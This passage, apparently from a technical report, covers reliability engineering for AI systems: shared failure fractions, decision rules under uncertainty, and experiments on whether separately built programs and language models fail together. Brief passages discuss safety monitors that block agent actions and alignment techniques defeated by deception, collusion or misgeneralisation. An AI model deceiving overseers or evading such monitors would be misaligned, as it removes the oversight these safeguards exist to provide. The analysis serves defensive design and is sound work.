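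Wang and colleagues use a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly, to find the worst case for a whole system. The spare units may run alongside the main one or wait switched off until it fails. The method recovers the joint distribution of lifetimes that produces the worst case, so a designer can judge whether it is believable.

The guarantee covers only distributions in the set, and the set must limit how the parts can fail together. If the designer adds a second identical unit but puts no limit on how the two lifetimes are related, then in the worst case both units fail early on the same 11% of missions, and the duplicate adds no protection. Wang and colleagues can extend their model to common-cause failures, but someone has to supply the figures for those failures.

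The means and spreads may also be wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy allocation under state‐dependent distributional uncertainty of component lifetimes*, work out how much of the guarantee then remains. This depends on how far the design exceeded its target and how sensitive the worst case is to each mean and spread. They tested their model on data from braking systems, for which engineers have recorded lifetimes to average. A new language model has no comparable record, and a fault that has never caused a failure contributes nothing to a mean time to failure.

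The method in Feizollahi (2012), *The robust deviation redundancy allocation problem with interval component reliabilities*, needs only an upper and a lower limit on each component's reliability. A later paper, *The robust redundancy allocation problem in series-parallel systems with budgeted uncertainty*, uses a "budgeted" set, which limits the components' total departure from their expected values. This avoids designing for the unlikely case in which every component is at its worst at once.

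### The shared fraction

For duplicates, the most important unknown is usually the shared fraction, the portion of a part's failure probability that comes from causes that defeat its duplicate too. Let one unit fail with probability *q* and let the shared fraction be β. A shared cause then defeats both units with probability β*q*. If no shared cause occurs, each unit fails independently with probability (*q* − β*q*) ÷ (1 − β*q*). The chance that both fail is therefore

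*F* = β*q* + (1 − β*q*) × [(*q* − β*q*) ÷ (1 − β*q*)]².

*F* ranges from *q*², the textbook value, when the two models share no failures, to *q* when they share all of them and the duplicate is useless. For rare failures, the second term is tiny and *F* is close to β*q*. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses and shares 20% of its failures with a second one, both fail together about once in 50,000 uses. If their failures were independent, that would happen once in 100 million uses.

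The formula can change which part to duplicate in the earlier example, where a program of reliability 0.8 is in series with a pump of reliability 0.9. With independent failures, duplicating the program gave a system reliability of 0.864, against 0.792 for duplicating the pump. This advantage shrinks as the shared fraction β grows. It disappears when *F* reaches 0.12, because 0.9 × (1 − 0.12) is also 0.792, and this happens at β = 5/9. If the programs share more than about 56% of their failures, the designer should duplicate the pump, even though it is the more reliable part.

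This assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If the pumps shared failures to the same degree as the programs, duplicating the program would be better at every shared fraction below 100%. The choice therefore depends on how much larger a fraction of their failures the programs share than the pumps do. Experiments can measure that for particular programs, but a designer often has to choose before anyone has run the experiments.

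### Choosing without a probability

If the designer has no idea what the shared fraction is and will not guess, three ideas from Manski apply. One is dominance, which means rejecting any option if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Here it rules out none of the duplicates, because each is better in some cases.

The maximin rule is to pick the option with the best worst result. Minimax regret is to find, for each option and each case, how far the option falls short of the best choice for that case, and then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With *w*(*c*, *s*) for the value of option *c* in case *s*, the regret is

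max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *d* runs over all the options.

| | Nothing shared | Everything shared | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the program | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.072 |
| Duplicate the pump | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Maximin favours the pump, while the two options tie exactly under minimax regret. If the designer is sure that the programs share at most 90% of their failures, the worst result from duplicating the program rises to 0.738 and its largest regret falls to 0.054, so minimax regret favours the program. Maximin still favours the pump unless that limit is below 56%.

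Manski also considers splitting a population between two treatments, and the same reasoning applies to an operator with many identical systems. If half of them get a second program and half get a second pump, the average shortfall is at most 0.036, half the maximum for either choice alone. The operator would also learn which half did better, a benefit that is not included in the regret calculation.

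### Three language models and a vote

In November 2026, Tunctürk and colleagues tried interval methods on a real system that reads a page from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard codes for a substance. They gave saved pages for nine substances to three models, ten times each, and excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right codes. In the redundant version, a simple program kept each code that a majority of the models reported.

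Two substances had a single hazard statement and seven had more than one. The researchers assumed that 80% of real requests would involve substances with more than one. They used a set of priors to get an interval for each model, then calculated an interval for the vote from the models' separate results, assuming that the models fail independently and that the voting program fails once in 1,000 requests.

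| | Failed runs | Failure probability, by run | Failure probability, by substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (best) | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (middle) | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (weakest) | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote, calculated | – | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |

The vote was clearly better than the weakest model and probably better than the middle one, but not clearly better than the best. A company that knows which model is best would therefore have little reason to pay for the other two, though a company that does not know could use the vote to guard against having picked the weakest.

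Failures in the voting program can remove even this benefit. If it failed on 5% of requests, the interval for the whole arrangement would rise to 8.3–10.8%, close to that of the middle model alone. Adding models cannot bring the overall failure rate below that of the voting program. In the actual runs, the vote failed once in 90. A server error had removed one model, so the combining rule required the other two to agree on every code, and one of them left a code out.

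The last column of the table deserves the most weight, because ten runs on the same page are far from independent tests. All seven of Gemini's failures, for example, came from one substance. When each substance was counted once, the intervals for the best model and the vote overlapped almost entirely. The nine substances were also chosen ad hoc, and their hazard codes are public, so the models may have memorized some of them in training.

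The study also shows a limitation of the shared fraction. Raising it from zero to 100%, with a perfect voting program, moved the upper end of the vote's interval only from 6.1% to 7.1%. This looks reassuring, but the researchers applied the fraction to the failures of the best model, which had hardly any. The vote is more likely to fail because the two weaker models make the same mistake. If two events have probabilities *a* and *b* and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance of both lies anywhere between

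max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*),

as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On substances with several codes, the middle model's failure probability was about 10–13% and the weakest model's about 43%. They could therefore fail together on anything from none of these requests to 13% of them. In the experiment they never did, although independence predicted about three such runs. With so few substances this tells us little, because failures on one substance and on three others out of seven would miss each other by chance 57% of the time.

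### A worked comparison of four safeguards

The same methods can compare different kinds of safeguards. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a booking agent handles 10,000 requests a day and a fault would normally stay in service for 100 days, or a million uses. The company believes the fault causes between 50 and 500 failures per million uses, and each uncaught failure costs $1,000. The expected loss is the cost of the safeguard plus the expected harm, calculated as before (uses × failure probability × share not caught × harm per failure).

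The company is considering four safeguards:

- Faster repair costs $10,000 and removes the fault after 25 to 50 days instead of 100.
- A monitor costs $40,000, including the cost of false alarms, and misses 20% to 60% of the failures.
- A duplicate costs $60,000. The agent acts only if a second model agrees, and the shared fraction is between 10% and 70%.
- A cap on exposure limits the agent to 100,000 uses until someone has reviewed its behaviour. The company loses a benefit of 20 cents on each of the other 900,000 uses, or $180,000.

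The table gives the losses in thousands of dollars.

| | Share of failures left | Loss at 50 failures per million | Loss at 500 failures per million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 50 | 500 | 390 |
| Faster repair | 25–50% | 22.5–35 | 135–260 | 150 |
| Monitor | 20–60% | 50–70 | 140–340 | 230 |
| Duplicate | 10–70% | 65–95 | 110–410 | 275 |
| Cap on exposure | 10% | 185 | 230 | 162.5 |

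Faster repair is better than doing nothing for every value in the ranges, so the company can rule out doing nothing without learning anything more. If the fault causes fewer than 100 failures per million uses, faster repair is also the best of the four options, whatever the values of the other unknowns.

Above that rate, the best safeguard depends on figures the company does not have. At 500 failures per million, the duplicate beats the slowest repair if the two models share less than 40% of their failures, but it beats the fastest repair only if they share less than 15%. The monitor's ranking similarly depends on its coverage, which is also uncertain. Each of the four safeguards is the best choice for some combination of values.

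The cap is expensive, but its effect is the easiest to predict because the company sets the number of uses. It has the smallest worst loss, $230,000, so maximin favours it. Minimax regret favours faster repair, because the cap would waste about $160,000 if the fault turned out to be rare. Neither rule counts the cap's effect on unforeseen failures. Manski points out that decision theory works with a list of "known unknowns" and does not cover possibilities that nobody listed. A cap reduces the number of these failures too, while a monitor may not recognise them and engineers cannot repair a fault they have not noticed.

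### Are these rules too cautious?

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often choose a few scenarios just as arbitrarily. The comparison of safeguards supports their objection. Both rules would favour faster repair if the company lowered its upper limit from 500 failures per million to 200, and the cap if it raised the limit to 1,000. They disagree only when the limit is between about 425 and 530. The choice of range therefore matters more here than the choice of rule, and a company should report how its decision changes with the range.

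Anderson and Zachary also object that minimax regret can depend on options that nobody would choose. At an upper limit of 600 failures per million, the rule selects the cap. With the duplicate removed from the list, it selects faster repair, because repair is no longer compared with what a good duplicate might have achieved. They warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this through the options they submit. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, does not regard the objection as a sound reason to reject the rule, and notes that the statistician Herman Chernoff, who raised it in 1954, offered little argument for it beyond his own feeling. Manski's view is reasonable when a company draws up its own list in good faith. If vendors supply the options, though, the company should repeat the calculation with some of them removed.

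Maximin can fairly be criticized as too cautious. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One of six bets always pays 2.35. It has the best worst-case average, so maximin chooses it, but for every possible chance of heads some other bet has a higher average. Anderson and Zachary point out that if every option does badly in some disaster, maximin selects the one that does slightly less badly there, even if it does much worse everywhere else. Minimax regret avoids this because regret measures only the difference that the choice makes. They compared the rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average cost of 0.329 compared with 0.343 under the worst-cost rule.

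A rough judgement about probability can make the choice less cautious without a precise estimate. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners rank scenarios, for example by judging an extreme one no likelier than a central one. Suppose the company in the comparison considers only the two ends of its range and believes that 500 failures per million is no likelier than 50. The highest average failure rate is then 275 per million. At that rate, faster repair would lose $147,500 on average, the monitor $205,000, the cap $207,500 and the duplicate $252,500, so faster repair is now the best choice under the cautious rule too. Most companies could defend such a weak judgement, and those that can should use it.

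### Safeguards that fail together

The company could buy both faster repair and a monitor for $50,000. At the pessimistic end of the ranges, half of the failures outlast the repair and the monitor misses 60%. If the two are independent, 30% of the failures get through both and the total loss is $200,000, which is lower than the worst-case loss with any single safeguard. But conspicuous failures are easy for a monitor to catch and also lead to quick repairs, while quiet ones may escape both. In the worst case, the monitor misses every failure that outlasts the repair. Half of the failures then get through and the total loss is $300,000, which is $40,000 more than with faster repair alone because the company pays for the monitor and it prevents no additional losses.

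Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit of combining methods for keeping AI systems from causing catastrophic harm depends on whether those methods fail in the same conditions. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail with probability one in ten billion if they were independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always failed in the same conditions. A less reliable safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a reliable one if it shares fewer failures with the safeguards already in place. For example, if the existing safeguard fails 1% of the time, adding a second that also fails 1% of the time and shares half of its failures with the first reduces the probability that both fail to about 0.5%. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, but independently, reduces it to 0.1%.

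Dung and Mai judged which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. The three techniques that are cheapest to use train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or labels from a weaker supervisor, and they shared nearly all their weaknesses. Two others, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other better. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty. The only condition that clearly defeated both was that a model behaves well in training but generalises from it in dangerous ways. That condition threatened six of the seven techniques.

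Dung and Mai say that these are judgements, not measurements, and their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. The list is most useful for deciding which pairs of techniques to test together, because it gives no probabilities and two techniques that share a weakness would not necessarily fail on the same occasion. The argument about correlation does not depend on the details of the list, and it applies as much to a company's monitors and duplicates as to training methods.

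When the relationship between two sources of error is unknown, a monitor can still use bounds that hold whatever that relationship is. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance that they contain confidential information at 45% for one and 25% for the other. A rule that blocks any message above 50% would let both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and can be as high as 70% if they are not. The researchers' monitor calculates such an upper bound for a whole chain of actions and blocks the next action if the bound is too high. As a result, it sometimes blocks a safe action. The bound also depends on accurate individual error rates, which the researchers assume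 an attacker cannot change.

### Paying for a check that may have degraded

A shared weakness can also be present only some of the time. An AI agent that writes code may check its work by running tests. This takes few resources, but if the tool that runs the tests is faulty, the check may fail when it is needed. An independent reviewer takes more resources but does not depend on the tool. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models the choice between these two checks in a chain of agents that pass work to one another.

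They first show why some checking is necessary. Let each agent introduce a new error with probability *g*, and let a check catch an error inherited from the previous agent with probability ρ. In a long chain, the share of faulty work settles at

*g* ÷ (*g* + ρ − *g*ρ).

If *g* is 2% and nobody checks the work, all of it eventually becomes faulty. If checks catch 80% of the inherited errors, the faulty share settles at about 2.5%. Even perfect checks could not get it below 2%, because in this model they catch only inherited errors.

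The right check depends on the probability *b* that the tool has degraded. For example, suppose inherited errors would cost an average of $10 per item without a check. Running the tests costs $1 per item and catches 80% of the errors when the tool is healthy but only 20% when it has degraded. The reviewer costs $4 per item and catches 90% in either case. The expected cost per item is then $3 + $6*b* with the tests and $5 with the reviewer, so the company should switch to the reviewer once *b* exceeds one third.

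If inherited errors cost only $4 per item, the reviewer is never worthwhile, because reviewing costs $4.40 in total and doing nothing costs $4. The tests are the cheapest option until *b* reaches about 92%, and beyond that it is cheaper not to check. This is sensible for small errors, but it depends on knowing what an error costs. A company that left a rare and very expensive failure out of its average could stop checking when it most needed to.

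Anand and Singh tested the policy only in simulations. Switching between checks did better than a fixed mixture at the same cost when the warning signals were informative and the best check differed between a healthy and a degraded tool. Switching gained nothing when the signals carried no information. The model also assumes that a check reveals nothing about the state of the tool. In practice, an engineer who sometimes ran both the tests and the reviewer on the same item would learn from their disagreements whether the tool had degraded. The model therefore undervalues the occasional use of an expensive, independent check.

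## Experiments on redundancy: do separately made programs and models fail together?

The backup computer on the Ariane 5 rocket failed in the same way as the main one because both ran the same program. N-version programming, proposed in the late 1970s, is meant to avoid this by taking a vote between separately written versions. Several experiments since the 1980s have measured how often such versions fail together, first with programs written by students and recently with programs and answers from language models.

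### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, reads radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a shared set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

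Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the reference or if the program crashed. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so they estimated that the million tests were equivalent to about twenty years of operation.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But the failures often coincided, with more than one program failing on 1,255 inputs.

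| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would happen even if the programs failed independently. To allow for this, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate the probability *P* that two or more would fail on the same input by chance. With *n* tests and *K* observed coincidences, the test statistic is

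*z* = (*K* − *nP*) ÷ √(*nP*(1 − *P*)).

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. The actual number was ten times as high. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. If failures were independent, the chance of eight programs failing together even once in the experiment would be less than one in a trillion.

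Programs from different universities failed together, although shared mistakes might be more expected among students at the same university. For each of the six Virginia programs that failed at least once, the next table shows the largest number of failures it shared with any one California program.

| Virginia program | Failures in a million tests | Most shared with one California program |
|---|---|---|
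| 1 | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| 9 | 53 | 2 (4%) |
| 7 | 71 | 71 (100%) |
| 8 | 323 | 323 (100%) |
| 6 | 1,149 | 15 (1%) |
| 3 | 2,297 | 325 (14%) |

Three of the six programs failed only on inputs where a particular program from the other side of the country also failed. Program 6 shared hardly more failures than chance would produce. The shared fraction ranged from about 1% to 100%, even though the programs were written from the same specification and tested in the same way. The fraction also depends on which program's failures are used as the total. Program 8 shared all of its failures with California's program 20, but these made up only 35% of program 20's 936 failures.

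About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were slips. For example, one programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. The shared faults tended to be misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This omission made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37 of the same tests. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made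 several of the shared mistakes.

### The dispute over the result

Voting still made the programs much more reliable. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written nearly five years later, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote between three, which is roughly 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, a vote would have failed on about one input in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that predictions based on it might be far too optimistic.

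The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the method, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students who followed no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the specification was only six pages. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. One critic also argued that if a majority of versions are wrong in different ways, the voter will detect the disagreement, so the system does not produce a wrong result.

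Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs were more reliable than any for which the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails when versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. The critics had not reported a test of independence for the Los Angeles programs. A later NASA project, whose team included one of the critics, tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence.

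The reply is convincing on the main point, but the objection about disagreements has some merit. Knight and Leveson count a missing answer as a failure, which is right for an aircraft that has to keep flying. It is less clearly right for the Swedish railway system they mention, which turns the signals red if its two programs disagree.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, raises a different doubt about the anti-missile task itself. A launch condition is true if any one set of radar points satisfies it, so a program's mistake on one set stays hidden when another set satisfies the condition. Even unrelated mistakes in two programs therefore tend to show on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this effect could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, so the task may be close to a worst case.

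Programs still did not fail independently in tasks with less of this masking. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, a vote between three programs reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four compared with a single program, mainly because programmers had misunderstood the problem in the same way. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30 for the same project. In a later flight-control experiment with much more thorough testing, the factor was about 13.

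### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Programmers who work separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalize this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They define the difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), as the share of all programmers who might have been hired whose program would fail on *x*. A program by a randomly chosen programmer fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over the operational profile.

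If two programmers are chosen independently, the chance that both their programs fail on a given input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of the average difficulty. The actual probability is higher by the variance of difficulty, which is positive unless all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Separate programming therefore cannot produce independent failures on any problem that has easy and hard cases.

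Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that 10% of programs fail on each of the others. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs chosen at random would both fail on one input in a million. In fact they would both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

If each of three programs has a chance θ of failing on an input, a majority vote between them fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, this is 2.8% on the hard inputs and 0.028% overall, so a single program fails 3.6 times as often as the vote. If the programs failed independently, a single program would fail more than 300 times as often.

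Adding more versions makes failure less likely on inputs that fewer than half of the programmers get wrong, but more likely on inputs that more than half get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote among three fails on it 65% of the time, and a larger vote fails more often still. With a very large number of versions, the system would fail on exactly the inputs that most programmers get wrong.

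### When joint failures are rarer than chance

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers come from one population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider versions developed by different methods. If the difficulty of an input is θ_A under method A and θ_B under method B, the chance that one program of each kind fails is

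E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. The pair is then more reliable than two programs that fail independently, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out.

The earlier example shows how different the methods have to be. Suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, on which 10% of its programs fail. If the two sets do not overlap, a program from one method never fails on the same input as a program from the other. If a tenth of the hard inputs are the same, the joint failure rate is one in 100,000, which is still ten times the rate for independent failures. To match the independent rate, the methods can share at most 1% of their hard inputs.

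Negative covariance does occur. Bishop describes an experiment on a reactor protection program written by three teams in England, Norway and Finland. The researchers could switch each fault on or off and measure how often any two caused failures together. Some pairs never did. A function in one program could go wrong only by giving 1 when the answer was 0, and the matching function in another program only by giving 0 when the answer was 1, so at least one of them was always right. Nobody had planned this. Other pairs caused failures together far more often than chance would predict, mostly because of gaps in the requirements that all three teams had worked from.

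### The same experiment with coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, which is one reason N-version programming remained rare. Coding agents, which write and test programs themselves, make extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the anti-missile experiment with agents instead of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They made 69 attempts at the program, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

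The agents' programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, fewer than the students' 702. Twenty-one failed at least once, the same number as in 1986, and 27 never failed. (Ron and colleagues give the 1986 figure as 24, but the original table shows 21.) At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Using different languages and different agents did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because the smallest circle containing the points has the longest side as its diameter.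 Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like the students' geometry mistakes.

They then formed all 17,296 possible trios and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios had no failures at all. If the failures had been independent, the average would have fallen to about 0.3.

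The average combines trios in which voting removed every failure, which were the majority, with trios that failed on an average of 416 inputs and never more than 419. In the trios that failed, two programs with the same circle mistake outvoted the third, so voting removed almost none of the failures that mistake caused. If 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault, 31% of the trios would contain at least two of them, very close to the 32% that failed.

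Voting was still useful against the worst programs. A company that picked one version blindly could have ended up with the one that failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. But a company that could run the million tests would not need voting, because it could pick a program that never failed from among the 27.

### Voting on a wider range of problems

One specification from the 1980s is a narrow basis for conclusions about coding agents, and the models may have seen it in training. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered 224 programming-contest problems with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how much of the possible benefit a vote achieved:

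effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Voting raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the shares were only 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

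The most effective pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. No combination beat the best single model. The study left out the largest models of the time, so these figures may not hold for them.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared ordinary tests with edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. They scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average was 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of this difference arises because each problem had about 21 edge cases but only 10 ordinary tests, and the score rises with more tests even if the correlation stays the same. Converted to correlation coefficients, the averages are roughly 0.68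 and 0.77. Programs still seem to fail together more on unusual inputs, but the difference is smaller after this conversion.

Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying problem, so test results alone might make them seem more diverse than they were. In one task, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most had the same flaw: they used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the arrangement.

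### Questions that every model gets wrong

Many systems use several language models to answer questions directly, without writing a program first. A vote combines their answers, while a router picks one model for each question. In either case the system returns an answer that one of the models gave, so it cannot be right when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a limit. If the all-fail rate is *a*, the accuracy of any vote or router is at most 1 − *a*, and the most it can gain over the best single model is

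(error rate of the best model) − *a*.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. The best model got 16.4% of them wrong, and all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A router that always chose a model with the right answer, when there was one, could therefore have beaten the best model by 11.2 percentage points. The all-fail rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key could also make it look as if every model had failed a problem.

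Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that this does not determine the all-fail rate when there are three or more models. For example, suppose there are four equally common types of question and two pools of three models.

| Question type | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
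| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so any two models' errors are independent, with zero correlation. But the all-fail rate is zero in the first pool and 25% in the second.

The example also shows that the limit does not predict how accurate a pool will be in practice. A perfect router would be right every time in the first pool and 75% of the time in the second. A majority vote would be right only 25% of the time in the first pool, where two models are usually wrong together, and 75% of the time in the second.

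With real models, pairwise correlations made the all-fail rate look too low. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to them, and it predicted an all-fail rate of 2.1% on the mathematics problems, less than half of what was observed. The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as the pool grew. The likely reason is that some questions defeat every model. Suppose this is true of 5% of questions, and that on the others each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently. The all-fail rate with *m* models is

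0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^*m*,

which is 6.0% for two models, 5.1% for three and 5.0% for ten. After the third model, there is almost nothing left to gain. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these are inputs with a difficulty of 1.

Question format also affects how often all models fail together. On a set of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models got each question right. Chen then gave models 79 of the questions without the answer options, and every model failed the same ten. When dozens of models choose from a few options, one will often be right by luck. An all-fail rate from a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence about a system that has to produce its own answers.

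Real votes and routers fell well short of the limit. Chen tested votes among all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on an easier set of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder one, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. The best of four routers achieved about 9% of the available gain, and the uncertainty range included zero. Diversity helped when the models were about equally accurate. A vote among three different models of this kind was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model.

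### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

A system that acts only when two models agree has a different weakness, which is that both may give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the system can detect the disagreement and ask a person. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same answer. For 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly between the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

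Some of this agreement is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A buyer who picks the two best models from different suppliers may therefore get less protection than expected.

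Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose which models to pair. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them together. They compared this with the models' shared errors on ten other sets of questions, after correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance, shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious measure, made almost no difference by itself. Compression might help a company avoid a bad pairing, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than would be expected by chance.

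### A million steps without an error

Voting has also succeeded on a very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER asked a language model for one move per call, repeated each call, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other.

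Suppose that a single reply is wrong once in 200 times and that the errors are independent. Without voting, a full solution would contain about 5,200 errors. If the system waits for a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins a given step with probability

1 ÷ (1 + (0.995 ÷ 0.005)³),

or about one in eight million, and the whole solution has an 88% chance of being free of errors. Most of the cost comes from the first three calls at each step, because few steps need more.

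This seems to conflict with the results of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that programs from a single model gained the least from voting. The difference comes from the task. Each move in the puzzle is a small decision with one right answer, and a model that usually gets such decisions right makes scattered mistakes, which repeated calls correct. A contest problem requires choosing an approach, and a model that chooses the wrong one will often choose it again.

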